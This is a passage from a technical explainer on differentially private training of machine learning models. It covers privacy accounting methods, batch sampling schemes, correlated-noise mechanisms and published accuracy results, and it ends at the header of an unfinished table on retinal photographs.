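where E is the average over the step's randomness. The larger λ is, the more κ depends on rare, large losses.

Log moments add up over the steps. The total loss L is the sum of the losses at each step, so e^(λL) is a product with one factor per step, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. A later step may depend on the results of earlier ones, so the accountant uses the highest value κ can have at each step, whatever the earlier results were.

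Markov's inequality then turns the sum into a guarantee. A positive quantity whose average is A exceeds a threshold t with probability at most A/t. Applied to e^(λL) and the threshold e^(λε), it gives

Pr[L > ε] ≤ e^(κ(λ) − λε)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (κ(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

This holds for every λ, so the accountant tries many values and keeps the smallest ε.

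For a Gaussian step with a small sampling rate, κ(λ) is approximately q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1) · λ(λ + 1)/2. In the example run, the best λ is about 19, which makes κ(λ) 0.00123 for each step and 12.3 for the whole run. Since ln(1/δ) is 11.5, ε is (12.3 + 11.5)/19, or 1.25. Abadi and colleagues calculated the moments by numerical integration and got 1.26.

If the run continues to 40,000 steps, ε rises to 2.55 under the moments accountant and to 24.22 under strong composition. ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ, where q is the sampling rate, T is the number of steps and σ is the noise multiplier. A curator who wants to train four times as long at the same ε therefore has to double the noise.

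### Rényi, zero-concentrated and Gaussian differential privacy

In 2017 Ilya Mironov turned the moments into a definition of privacy called Rényi differential privacy. The Rényi divergence of order α is κ(λ)/λ, where α = λ + 1. Che and Xu (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, describe the divergence as close to an average of the loss when α is near 1 and moving towards the worst case as α grows. The accountant tracks the divergence at several orders, adds up each one over the training steps and converts to ε at the end.

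Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke defined in 2016, replaces the list with a single number ρ. The divergence of every order α above 1 must be at most ρα. A Gaussian step has ρ = 1/(2σ²), the values for successive steps add up, and the total converts to

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

For the fixed-order training, where Maria's record takes part in 100 known steps, ρ is 100/32, or about 3.1, and ε is about 15. This is close to the exact value of 13 and easy to work out by hand. But random sampling doesn't improve the zCDP guarantee. The zCDP condition has to hold at every order, and at very high orders only the most revealing results matter, which are almost as revealing with sampling as without it. zCDP therefore suits training methods that don't rely on secret batches.

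An (ε, δ) guarantee limits how accurately an attacker can tell whether Maria's record was used. As Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) explain in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, the rate of false alarms plus e^ε times the rate of misses must be at least 1 − δ, and the same must hold with the two rates swapped. Gaussian differential privacy, which Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su proposed in 2019, limits the attacker's accuracy with one parameter, μ. The attacker's task must be at least as hard as deciding, from a single draw, whether a bell curve of standard deviation 1 is centred on 0 or on μ.

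This fits long training runs because the sum of many small independent losses approaches a bell curve. For DP-SGD with small q,

μ ≈ q · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

In the example run, μ is about 0.25. An attacker who accepts false alarms 5% of the time can then detect Maria's record at most about 8% of the time. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this μ corresponds to an ε of about 0.94.

However, the formula is an approximation and can give an ε that is far too low. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) considers a single pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Each example is drawn about once, so its total loss is not a sum of many small losses. The formula gives an ε below 0.3, while a numerical calculation gives 1.96. μ is therefore useful for planning a run but unsafe as the basis of a published guarantee.

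### Following the whole distribution

Numerical accountants start from the probability distribution of the privacy loss in one step and divide it into narrow intervals, rounding so that the final ε is never too low. They then calculate the distribution of the sum over all steps, using the fast Fourier transform to make this quick even for thousands of steps. Finally, they apply the exact condition for (ε, δ) to the result. This method avoids both the loss of information in the moments and the bell-curve approximation.

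| Method | ε for the run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Adding up the ε of each step | about 220 |
| Strong composition | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 |
| Gaussian approximation | about 0.94 |

In this run a numerical accountant would give nearly the same result as the Gaussian approximation, because each of the 10,000 losses is small. The moments method gives a higher figure, 1.26, because its last step uses Markov's inequality, which overstates the probability of a large loss. The difference is wider in the single pass with σ = 0.5, where Chua and colleagues got 3.43 with Rényi divergences and 1.96 with the full distribution.

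*Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) describes numerical accounting as the standard for DP-SGD, and Google, Microsoft and Meta all publish software for it. A curator has good reason to prefer it because it gives a lower ε for the same noise, so the curator can add less noise to reach a given ε. If the noise stays the same, switching accountants changes the proven limit on privacy loss but not the model or its actual privacy.

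### Shuffled batches

All these calculations assume Poisson sampling, the independent random draw that begins each DP-SGD step. Most training software uses shuffled batches of equal size instead. Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that batches were shuffled in practice, but that they assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Ponomareva and colleagues call it "common, though inaccurate" to train with shuffled batches and report the guarantee for Poisson sampling.

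Chua and colleagues measured how much this matters for a single pass of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Noise multiplier σ | ε with Poisson sampling, at most | ε with shuffling, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 10.99 |
| 1.3 | 0.031 | 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, training in a fixed, known order has an ε of 10.997, so shuffling protects the data hardly any better than keeping the order fixed.

The fixed batch size causes the extra loss. Suppose Maria's clipped gradient is +1, everyone else's is −1, and each batch holds 100 examples. Before noise is added, every batch sums to −100 except Maria's, which sums to −98. If a blank record takes her place, that batch sums to −99. The observer has to decide whether one unknown batch out of 10,000 is higher than the rest by 2 or by 1. With σ = 0.5, the largest of 10,000 noise values is about 1.9, so a shift of 2 often rises above the noise in the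 other batches, while a shift of 1 rarely does. With Poisson sampling, Maria's example doesn't displace anyone else's, so the observer has to tell a shift of 1 from no shift, which is much harder.

This dataset is contrived, but differential privacy has to hold for every dataset. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested more realistic ones in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, using attacks that give a lower limit on the true ε. They trained a small network on pictures of clothing with shuffled batches and a claimed ε of 1. The measured ε was 3.46 with batches of 100, above the claimed value, and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. With the strongest attackers and the settings used for leading private models, they found true privacy losses up to four times those claimed.

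Some software shuffles improperly, either by shuffling only the part of the data that fits in memory or by forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. At a claimed ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 0.29 for the first shortcut and 1.00 for the second. They found one or the other in 2.6% of public code repositories for ordinary machine learning.

For some high values of ε, shuffling is the more private method. But nobody has yet found a tight upper limit on its privacy loss, so a curator who shuffles cannot simply use a corrected formula.

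### Poisson sampling with a size limit

Using the sampling method that the accountant assumes is safer. Dummy examples can pad small batches to a standard size, as in JAX-Privacy, but a random batch can also be too large. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) solves this with truncated Poisson sampling, which pads smaller batches to a maximum size B and randomly drops examples from larger ones.

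The usual analysis doesn't cover dropped examples, so δ has to increase by T(1 + e^ε) times the probability that a batch exceeds B. If batches hold 1,000 examples on average and B is 1,250, this adds less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ to a δ of 10⁻⁵ over the run with 10,000 steps. The main drawback is extra computing time, since dummy examples fill about a fifth of each batch.

They tested the method on 46 million records of online advertisements, predicting whether a person would click. At the same σ, truncated Poisson sampling and shuffling produced about equally good models. When they gave shuffling the higher σ it needs for the same guarantee, Poisson sampling did better at low ε and slightly worse at high ε. This comparison favoured shuffling, because they used a lower bound on the noise it needs. Without privacy, Poisson sampling did worse than shuffling, possibly because it leaves out about 37% of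 the examples in a single pass.

When a batch is full, adding Maria's example pushes out someone else's, so the sum can change by two gradients instead of one. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, reduces the waste by counting this doubled sensitivity only in proportion to how often batches overflow. The resulting guarantee depends on the size of the dataset, and Ganesh advises against combining it with other private computations on the same data.

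Feldman and colleagues remove the doubling. They add a random number of dummies to each batch before cutting it to size, so that if Maria's example is missing, an extra dummy can take its place. In their tests, this raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which is about 32 for batches of 1,000. They report that recent large-scale private training of language models, including VaultGemma, has used truncated Poisson sampling.

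### Random allocation

Poisson sampling also lets some examples take part more often than others. In the run with 10,000 steps, each example takes part 100 times on average, but about 2% take part more than 120 times. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) argues that, at low noise, this variation raises the risk of a large privacy loss more than the extra randomness reduces it.

Random allocation puts each example into exactly k of the T steps, chosen at random and independently of the other examples. The batches still vary in size, which avoids the problem with shuffling. Feldman and Shenfeld report that, with Gaussian noise, random allocation gives slightly better privacy than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings at the same σ and average batch size.

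A curator cannot always enter the same q into a Poisson accountant. Che and Xu prove that this is safe for Rényi divergences of integer order 2 or higher, when measuring how detectable the removal of a record is. It is not safe for accountants that track the whole distribution, which need a separate method. Until recently, that method typically took more than an hour to give an accurate answer for long runs. Feldman and Shenfeld reduced one such calculation to 0.012 seconds and lowered the proven ε from 0.985 to 0.92.

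Smaller batches cannot make up for very low noise under any of these sampling methods. Van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, cite a proof that one pass of M steps has no significant worst-case guarantee if σ is below 1/√(2 ln M). This limit is 0.23 for 10,000 steps and still 0.19 for a million. The proof covers shuffling and random allocation, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) extends such limits to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

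### Which datasets count as neighbours

The standard formulas for Poisson sampling compare datasets with and without Maria's record. If the guarantee must also cover replacing her record, the sensitivity doubles. In the 10,000-step run, this raises μ from 0.25 to 0.50 and ε from about 0.94 to about 2.0. The curator would need roughly twice the noise to keep the original ε.

Many recent papers use a third definition, zero-out neighbours, which replaces Maria's record with a blank one whose gradient is always zero. The guarantee means the same as for adding or removing a record, but the dataset stays the same size. Researchers can therefore compare Poisson sampling with shuffling, which needs a fixed number of records to fill its batches.

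The accountant has to match both the sampling method and the definition of neighbours. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) proves separate theorems for different combinations, including Poisson sampling with replacement.

### The cost of tuning

Curators usually train several models with different learning rates, clipping norms and batch sizes, then publish the best one. If they compare the models on private data, the choice itself reveals something about that data. For example, if one unusual record makes training fail at high learning rates, publishing a model trained at a low rate hints that the record was there.

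The simplest remedy is to count every trial run. The total μ grows with the square root of the number of runs, so 25 runs like the example run would raise μ from 0.25 to 1.27 and ε from about 0.94 to about 5.8.

But the curator releases only one model, and better methods use this. In Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke's approach, the curator draws the number of runs at random, picks random settings for each and publishes only the best result. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) puts the total privacy loss of such methods as low as two to three times that of a single run.

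A curator can also avoid most of the tuning trials. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the learning rate during training by fitting a curve to noisy loss values, which uses about 1% of the privacy budget. Tuning on public data uses none of the budget, but the settings it finds may not be the best for the private data.

According to Wei and colleagues, most published work ignores the privacy lost in tuning. A reported ε therefore often covers only the last run, even when the curator chose that run's settings by looking at the same private data many times. When Wei and colleagues included the loss from tuning, methods with fewer settings to try gained an advantage.

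### When only the last model is released

The accountants described so far assume that the observer sees the noisy gradient at every step, and therefore every intermediate model. The curator usually publishes only the final model, so the true privacy loss may be smaller.

For some models it is provably smaller. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) restates the known result that if the loss function is convex and smooth and the learning rate is not too high, a training step never moves two slightly different versions of a model further apart. If the loss function is also strongly convex, each step moves them closer by a fixed factor. Maria's influence on an early step then fades, while every later step adds fresh noise.

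A model with one weight shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every step uses all the data and multiplies existing differences by 0.9. If Maria's example pushes the weight by one unit at each step, the total push is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which never exceeds 10. The noise accumulates to a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − 0.81), or about 2.3σ. The ratio of push to noise therefore levels off at about 4.4/σ, even over a million steps. An observer would get the same ratio from 19 published steps. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares several analyses of this kind, and in all of them the privacy loss levels off as training continues.

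Neural networks don't have convex loss functions, and no such general result is possible for them. Meenatchi Annamalai showed in 2024, as Chua and colleagues report in *Scalable DP-SGD*, that the standard analysis with Poisson sampling cannot be improved without further assumptions, even if the observer sees only the last model. The proof constructs a loss function for which the final weights reveal as much as all the intermediate models together. Ordinary networks may well reveal less, but proving a better guarantee for them would require a property that the constructed example lacks.

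For neural networks, curators therefore still count the privacy loss from every step. Under this accounting, ε does not increase if any intermediate models are published or stolen.

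## Noise that is correlated between steps

Amplification by sampling depends on random, secret batches, which some curators cannot arrange. Phones usually take part in training only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so the time of day and the owners' habits affect whose data are in a batch. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of data that change over time, such as posts about current events. A model that has to keep up with such data should be trained on them in order, so the curator cannot mix old and new records at random.

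In the 10,000-step example run, using a fixed, known order removed amplification and raised ε from about 1 to about 13. Getting it back to 1 would take ten times as much noise. The alternative is to keep the order but change the noise, so that each step removes part of the noise earlier steps added.

### Why noise can cancel

With a fixed learning rate η, the weights after t steps are

θₜ = θ₀ − η(ĝ₁ + ĝ₂ + … + ĝₜ)

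where ĝ is the noisy gradient of a step. The weights depend only on the running sum of the gradients, so noise in one gradient does little lasting harm if a later step takes it out again. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, leads to a weighted running sum, and the same method works.

If the noise is independent between steps, later steps do not remove the noise added earlier. With a clipping norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in the sum of the clipped gradients has a standard deviation of √T after T steps, or 100 after 10,000 steps.

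The simplest remedy is to add a fresh draw of noise zₜ at each step and subtract a fraction λ of the previous draw. Every draw except the latest then has a weight of 1 − λ in the running sum. For λ = 0.99, the noise in the sum after 10,000 steps is 1.4 times as large as a single draw.

The draws have to be larger, however, because an observer can also add up the noisy gradients, which cancels most of the noise but leaves Maria's gradient in the sum. To keep the same guarantee, the curator has to multiply each draw by 1/√(1 − λ²), which is about 7.1. The noise in the running sum is therefore about 10, compared with 100 for independent noise. Setting λ = 1 to cancel each draw completely would give no improvement over independent noise, because each draw would have to be 100 times as large.

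### Four steps by hand

Tree aggregation, which dates from around 2010, is a way to publish running sums. For four steps, the curator computes seven totals: the four single gradients, the pairs g₁ + g₂ and g₃ + g₄, and the sum of all four. It adds independent noise to each total, then builds each running sum from as few noisy totals as possible. For example, the third running sum is the noisy total for g₁ + g₂ plus the noisy g₃.

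Each gradient appears in three of the seven totals. One example can therefore change the list of totals by a distance of up to √3, so each total needs noise with a standard deviation of √3. The third running sum uses two totals, so its noise has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.45. This is worse than independent noise, whose standard deviation is only 2 after four steps.

The tree does better than independent noise in longer runs. With T = 2ᵏ steps, each gradient appears in k + 1 totals, and no running sum needs more than k totals. The tree's largest error is √(k(k + 1)), which grows roughly as log T, while the largest error with independent noise grows as √T. The tree's largest error becomes the smaller of the two at 32 steps, and at 1,024 steps it is 10.5, compared with 32 for independent noise.

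### The general form

All these schemes are cases of one formula. Let G be a matrix with one gradient in each row, and let A be the matrix that turns gradients into running sums. For four steps, the rows of A are (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The curator chooses two matrices B and C with A = BC and releases

B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ

where Z is independent Gaussian noise. (C is the usual letter for this matrix as well as for the clipping norm, which stays at 1 here.) CG + Z is the Gaussian mechanism applied to CG, and multiplying by B is post-processing.

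If Maria takes part once, her gradient affects CG through a single column of C. The sensitivity is therefore the length of C's longest column, and the noise in Z must be σ times that length. The error in a running sum is this noise multiplied by the length of the corresponding row of B. Independent noise is the case where C is the identity matrix, which leaves G unchanged. The aim is to find a pair with short columns in C and short rows in B.

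One good choice is to set both B and C to the square root of A. For four steps, the first column of this square root is 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16, and each later column is the one before it moved down by one place. The first column and the last row both have length 1.22, so the error in the fourth running sum is 1.22 × 1.22, or 1.49.

| Noise in the running sum after | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
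| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent noise | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Binary tree | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Square root | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.49 |

Since B(CG + Z) equals A(G + C⁻¹Z), the curator can run DP-SGD as usual and change only the noise. At step 4 the curator adds z₄ − z₃/2 − z₂/8 − z₁/16, where each z has 1.22 times the standard deviation used in DP-SGD with independent noise. The total noise in that gradient has a standard deviation of 1.37, compared with 1 for independent noise. Correlating the noise makes the running sum of gradients more accurate, although each gradient is noisier.

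During training, later gradients depend on earlier noisy ones. Denisov and colleagues proved in 2022 that, with Gaussian noise, the privacy guarantee is still the same as if the curator had fixed all the weights in advance.

Pillutla and colleagues calculated the largest error for longer runs that use each example once. Their tree is an improved version with roughly half the error of the basic one.

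| Steps | Independent | Improved tree | Square root | BLT, 4 buffers | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 8.0 | 3.88 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.11 |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 5.89 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.96 |
| 8,192 | 90.5 | 7.39 | 3.94 | 3.94 | no figure |

### DP-FTRL, bands and buffers

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) brought tree aggregation to neural network training. Its algorithm, DP-FTRL, accepts the data in any order. At each step, it adds the new gradient to the tree and computes the next weights from the tree's noisy running sum. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", an older method whose basic form produces the same weights as ordinary gradient descent. Researchers now also use the name DP-FTRL for private training with other kinds of correlated noise.

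The tree needs about log₂ T noise vectors in memory, each as large as the model. For a model with 100 million weights, one vector takes about 400 megabytes, so a run of 10,000 steps needs 14 vectors, or 5.6 gigabytes. The optimal matrices and the square root both combine all the earlier draws at every step. Storing those draws would take 4 terabytes. The curator can instead regenerate them from their random seeds, but then it has to generate and add thousands of vectors at each step.

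A banded matrix limits this work because only the main diagonal of C and the b − 1 diagonals below it have nonzero entries. The curator therefore keeps only the last b − 1 noise vectors, which take about 25 gigabytes for the same model when b = 64. In a single pass over the data, narrow bands lose most of the gain in accuracy, because their error again grows roughly with √(T/b). They have advantages when people take part repeatedly or when the curator can also sample.

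Buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) matrices use less memory without this loss. They approximate the sequence 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on by a sum of a few sequences that each shrink by a constant factor. Each needs one buffer the size of the model. At every step the curator multiplies each buffer by its factor and adds the latest noise, which it can then discard. Four buffers take 1.6 gigabytes in the example, and their error in the table above is within 0.01 of the square root's.

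*DP-λCGD* (2026) narrows the band to two and uses essentially the same memory as DP-SGD. In its experiments, the method did better than DP-SGD and was competitive with much wider bands. Its success suggests that the error in the running sum is only a rough guide to how well a model learns. The paper also found that the best matrix depends on the problem and the loss function.

### How often and how far apart

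If Maria takes part more than once, her gradients affect several columns of C. Suppose she takes part in steps 1 and 2 of the four-step example with the square root, and both gradients point the same way. The two columns add up to (1, 1.5, 0.875, 0.6875), which has length 2.12. If she takes part in steps 1 and 4 instead, the columns overlap less and the length is 1.76. With independent noise it would be 1.41 in both cases.

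The guarantee for correlated noise therefore depends on both the number of a person's contributions and how far apart they are. The curator has to set a maximum number of participations and a minimum separation, enforce both, and scale the noise to the worst pattern they allow. Finding that pattern can be hard for a general matrix, but it is easy for a matrix with b bands if the separation is at least b, because the columns for a person's contributions then don't overlap. In that case, k participations multiply the sensitivity by √k, as with independent noise.

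When the privacy unit is a person or a phone, two different messages from the same phone count as two participations, so the same person or phone can participate more than once in a single pass over the messages.

Google trained language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, under such limits (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The phones computed gradients and sent them to Google's server. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for later runs of the same system. One run for an English model used 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7.38, and lasted 8,616 rounds over 85 days.

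Each phone could contribute once every 144 hours. Google needed an interval that left enough phones eligible at every hour of the day. It then calculated from the times at which rounds had finished that, by round 5,000, a phone could have contributed at most 8 times, with at least 561 rounds between contributions. Together with the noise multiplier and the BLT matrix, these two limits determined the zCDP guarantee.

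Random sampling would have been hard to arrange here. In a run for a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, and phones available at unpopular times were more likely to be chosen. Google's 2026 hardware-based system collects the data before training starts, so it could plan the schedule and limit participations to a maximum of 3, at least 1,822 rounds apart.

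The required noise also jumps whenever a run becomes long enough for some phone to take part one more time, as Daly and colleagues calculated for a population of ten million phones. They suggest choosing the length of the run and the number of phones per round so that training stops just before a jump.

### Correlated noise and random batches

A curator who can sample secretly can use either sampled DP-SGD or correlated noise, and which gives the better model depends on ε. Sampling helps most when ε is small. At a sampling rate of 0.001, it reduces a step's ε from 0.1 to about 0.0001, but from 10 to only 3.1. The benefit of cancelling noise doesn't shrink in this way, so correlated noise should give a better model than sampled DP-SGD once ε is large enough.

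Pillutla and colleagues reproduce a 2023 comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in which this happened at an ε of about 3. The exact figure is doubtful, because when Gu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison's banded method in *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature*, they could match its published accuracy only by tuning it on the test images. Such tuning is common in the field, but it makes results look better than they would be on new data.

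The curator can also combine the two methods by dividing the data into b equal groups, cycling through them, and drawing each batch at random from the current group. Nobody can then take part twice within b steps, which is the separation a matrix with b bands requires.

Drawing each batch from a single group weakens the amplification. With 50,000 examples, batches of 500 and b = 10, each batch contains 10% of a group of 5,000 instead of 1% of the whole dataset. Maria's group is used in only a tenth of the steps, but ε grows roughly with q√T/σ, so it is still about three times as high for the same noise multiplier. Adding bands cancels more noise but weakens the amplification further.

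With a single band, the method is plain DP-SGD, so a curator who chooses the number of bands b well should never do worse than DP-SGD. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, combining correlated noise with sampling beat sampled DP-SGD at every ε. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) also describes substantial gains from correlated noise, both with and without sampling. Privacy accounting for the combination is still developing. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) extends it to batches in which each example takes part a fixed number of times.

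Gu and colleagues also improved the choice of matrix. Noise moves the weights, so the next gradient is computed at a slightly different point. Where the loss curves upwards, that gradient partly corrects the error, so the noise needs less cancelling. Their method, NoiseCurve, estimates the curvature from public data with random labels, which uses none of the privacy budget. It then picks the banded matrix that should give the lowest final loss.

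| Task | ε | No privacy | DP-SGD | Banded noise | NoiseCurve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, photographs | 1 | 73.0% | 48.7% | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Small network, photographs | 5 | 73.0% | 54.6% | 55.4% | 58.1% |
| Pretrained language model, sentence pairs | 2 | 83.7% | 46.2% | 50.7% | 53.9% |
| Pretrained language model, sentence pairs | 5 | 83.7% | 54.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| Pretrained language model, sentence pairs | 8 | 83.7% | 63.8% | 69.6% | 73.4% |

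Banded noise gained up to nine percentage points over DP-SGD on the language task but less than one on the photographs. NoiseCurve added between half a point and four points in these tests. It cannot yet be used to train the largest private models, which have billions of weights, because estimating the curvature takes too much computation at that size.

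## How much accuracy the noise costs

Private training loses accuracy for three reasons. Clipping pulls the averaged gradient away from its true direction. Noise makes every step less precise. Large batches reduce the effect of the noise, but they use computing power that could have gone into a larger model.

Clipping seems to do the least damage. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* that an average of clipped gradients is generally not the gradient of any loss function. Training on that average therefore does not strictly minimise anything. Low clipping norms still work well in practice, which De and colleagues take as a sign that noise does more harm than the distortion from clipping. When McKenna and colleagues clipped gradients but added no noise, their language models behaved much as in ordinary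 training. With more computing power, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate.

The noise in an averaged gradient has a length of about σC√p/B, where p is the number of weights and B is the batch size. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured this noise for a small image network at ε = 4. With batches of 256 examples, the noise was about 17 times as long as the gradient. With batches of 4,096, the noise multiplier σ had to rise from 0.88 to 2.49 to keep the same ε, but the noise in the average was still less than a fifth as long as before.

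### The limit for convex models

For convex losses, theory gives a fairly exact answer. Bassily and colleagues studied the excess loss, which is the private model's average loss on the training data minus the lowest average loss that any weights could reach. In units where the possible weights span a distance of 1 and no gradient is longer than 1, their method has an excess loss of order

√p / (εn)

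where n is the number of examples. The expression leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation shows where it comes from. After T steps on a convex loss, gradient descent gets within about G/√T of the lowest loss, where G is the typical length of the gradients it follows. Suppose every step uses all the data. For a fixed ε, the noise multiplier then has to be about √T/ε, so the noise in the averaged gradient has a total length of about √(pT)/(εn). The true gradient adds at most 1 to G, which gives

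excess loss ≈ (1 + √(pT)/(εn)) / √T = 1/√T + √p/(εn)

More steps shrink the first term but not the second, because the extra noise cancels the benefit of the extra steps.

With 100 weights, 100,000 examples and ε = 1, the second term is 0.0001. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, it is 0.02. The proven guarantee also contains the factor log²(n/δ), which is about 500 in the second case for δ = 10⁻⁵. This raises the bound to about 10, which is useless because the excess loss cannot exceed 1 in these units. If the loss is strongly convex, the bound improves to roughly its square, p/(ε²n²).

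Bassily and colleagues also proved that no differentially private algorithm can keep its excess loss below √p/(εn) on every dataset, up to a constant factor. Their proof uses records that each hold p yes-or-no answers, and a linear loss whose minimum depends on the share of yes answers to each question. An algorithm with a much smaller excess loss would reveal these shares too accurately to be private. Each person's answers shift every share slightly, and over many questions the shifts add up until an observer can tell whether that person is in the data, which differential privacy forbids. If δ must be zero, the best possible excess loss is larger, of order p/(εn).

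Neither result settles how much accuracy neural networks lose. The guarantee requires a convex loss, and on a loss with many local minima, gradient descent may stop far from the lowest point even without noise. The lower limit comes from a worst-case dataset in which all p directions matter, whereas in a real network a few directions carry most of the gradient. Shanmugam and colleagues estimated that one layer's gradient had about 6 important directions before the noise was added and 483 after, so most of the noise was in directions where the gradient was small.

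Both results also compare the private model only with the best weights for the same model. A larger network can have a higher excess loss than a smaller one and still be more accurate, because its best weights fit the data better.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Abadi and colleagues reported the first DP-SGD results in 2016. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network recognised 90% of the test digits at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy was 67% at ε = 2 and 73% at ε = 8, compared with about 80% without privacy. The CIFAR-10 results relied on layers trained on public images.

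In 2020, private networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone still performed worse than methods from before deep learning. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) used a fixed formula that picks out edges and textures at several angles and scales. The formula doesn't depend on the training data, so applying it uses none of the privacy budget. A small network trained on these hand-made features reached 69.3% accuracy at ε = 3. The best previous private network trained directly on the pixels reached 66.2%, with a much weaker privacy guarantee of ε = 7.53.

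The models with hand-made features had more trainable weights than the networks they outperformed, so their advantage cannot have come from having fewer weights. Tramèr and Boneh attribute it to good features letting the model learn faster, which matters because private training works best with low learning rates and has a limited number of steps. A network trained on pixels needed about ten times as much private data to overtake the hand-made features. But these features limit accuracy even without privacy, as a linear model that uses them reaches only 71% on CIFAR-10.

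De and colleagues exceeded this accuracy limit in 2022 with a standard network, a 40-layer Wide ResNet. They started from a plain version and added one change at a time, at ε = 8.

| Change (each row keeps the earlier ones) | Accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images |
| --- | --- |
| Plain network, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% |
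| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Averaging the weights over recent steps | 79.7% |

Larger batches helped, but two other changes helped more. One was group normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals within each image. Image networks usually rescale these signals using averages over the whole batch, but private training rules this out because one image would then affect the gradients of all the others.

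The altered copies are random crops and mirror images. Ordinary training uses one such copy of an image at a time, but doing this in private training made the results worse because it adds random variation. De and colleagues averaged the gradients of all 16 copies of each image before clipping, so each image still contributed one gradient of length at most C and the extra copies did not weaken the privacy guarantee.

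With batches of 16,384 and 32 copies of each image, the network reached 81.4% accuracy on the official test images. The previous best at a similar ε was 71.7%, and the same network trained without privacy exceeds 95%. At ε = 1, the private network reached only 56.4%, below Tramèr and Boneh's 60.3%. As is common, these values of ε don't include the privacy lost in tuning.

A network trained with differential privacy on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand categories, named the right category 32.4% of the time at ε = 8. An earlier attempt had reached 6.9% at ε = 13.2.

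### Image results since 2022

Progress without public data has been slower since then. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) gives the best ImageNet accuracy at ε = 8 as 39.2%, achieved by Sander and colleagues. Shanmugam and colleagues instead credit DiSK, which filters the noise out of successive gradients, with the best reported result. On CIFAR-10, *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) names a method by Tang and colleagues as the best without public data. Their method first trains the network on images generated by random processes, which contain nobody's data.

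Some higher accuracy figures come with weaker privacy guarantees. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 83% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for the 2022 network. But its method protects only the images, while DP-SGD also protects the labels, which in a medical dataset may be the diagnoses.

Other gains depend on the baseline used for comparison. Shanmugam and colleagues replace each noisy gradient matrix with one that keeps its directions but gives them all equal strength. Because this is post-processing, it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. With large batches, it raised accuracy by up to 20.9 percentage points over their own DP-SGD baseline, but with small batches it mostly amplified the noise. Their best CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 4 was 50.3%, while De and colleagues had reached 73.5% at the same ε four years earlier.

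Mokhtari and colleagues tested whether methods that work on everyday photographs also work on data that need protection. They used 224,316 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and 35,126 retinal photographs from EyePACS. Doctors use retinal photographs to look for eye damage from diabetes. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with the condition above one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

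| Retina photographs, no public data | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
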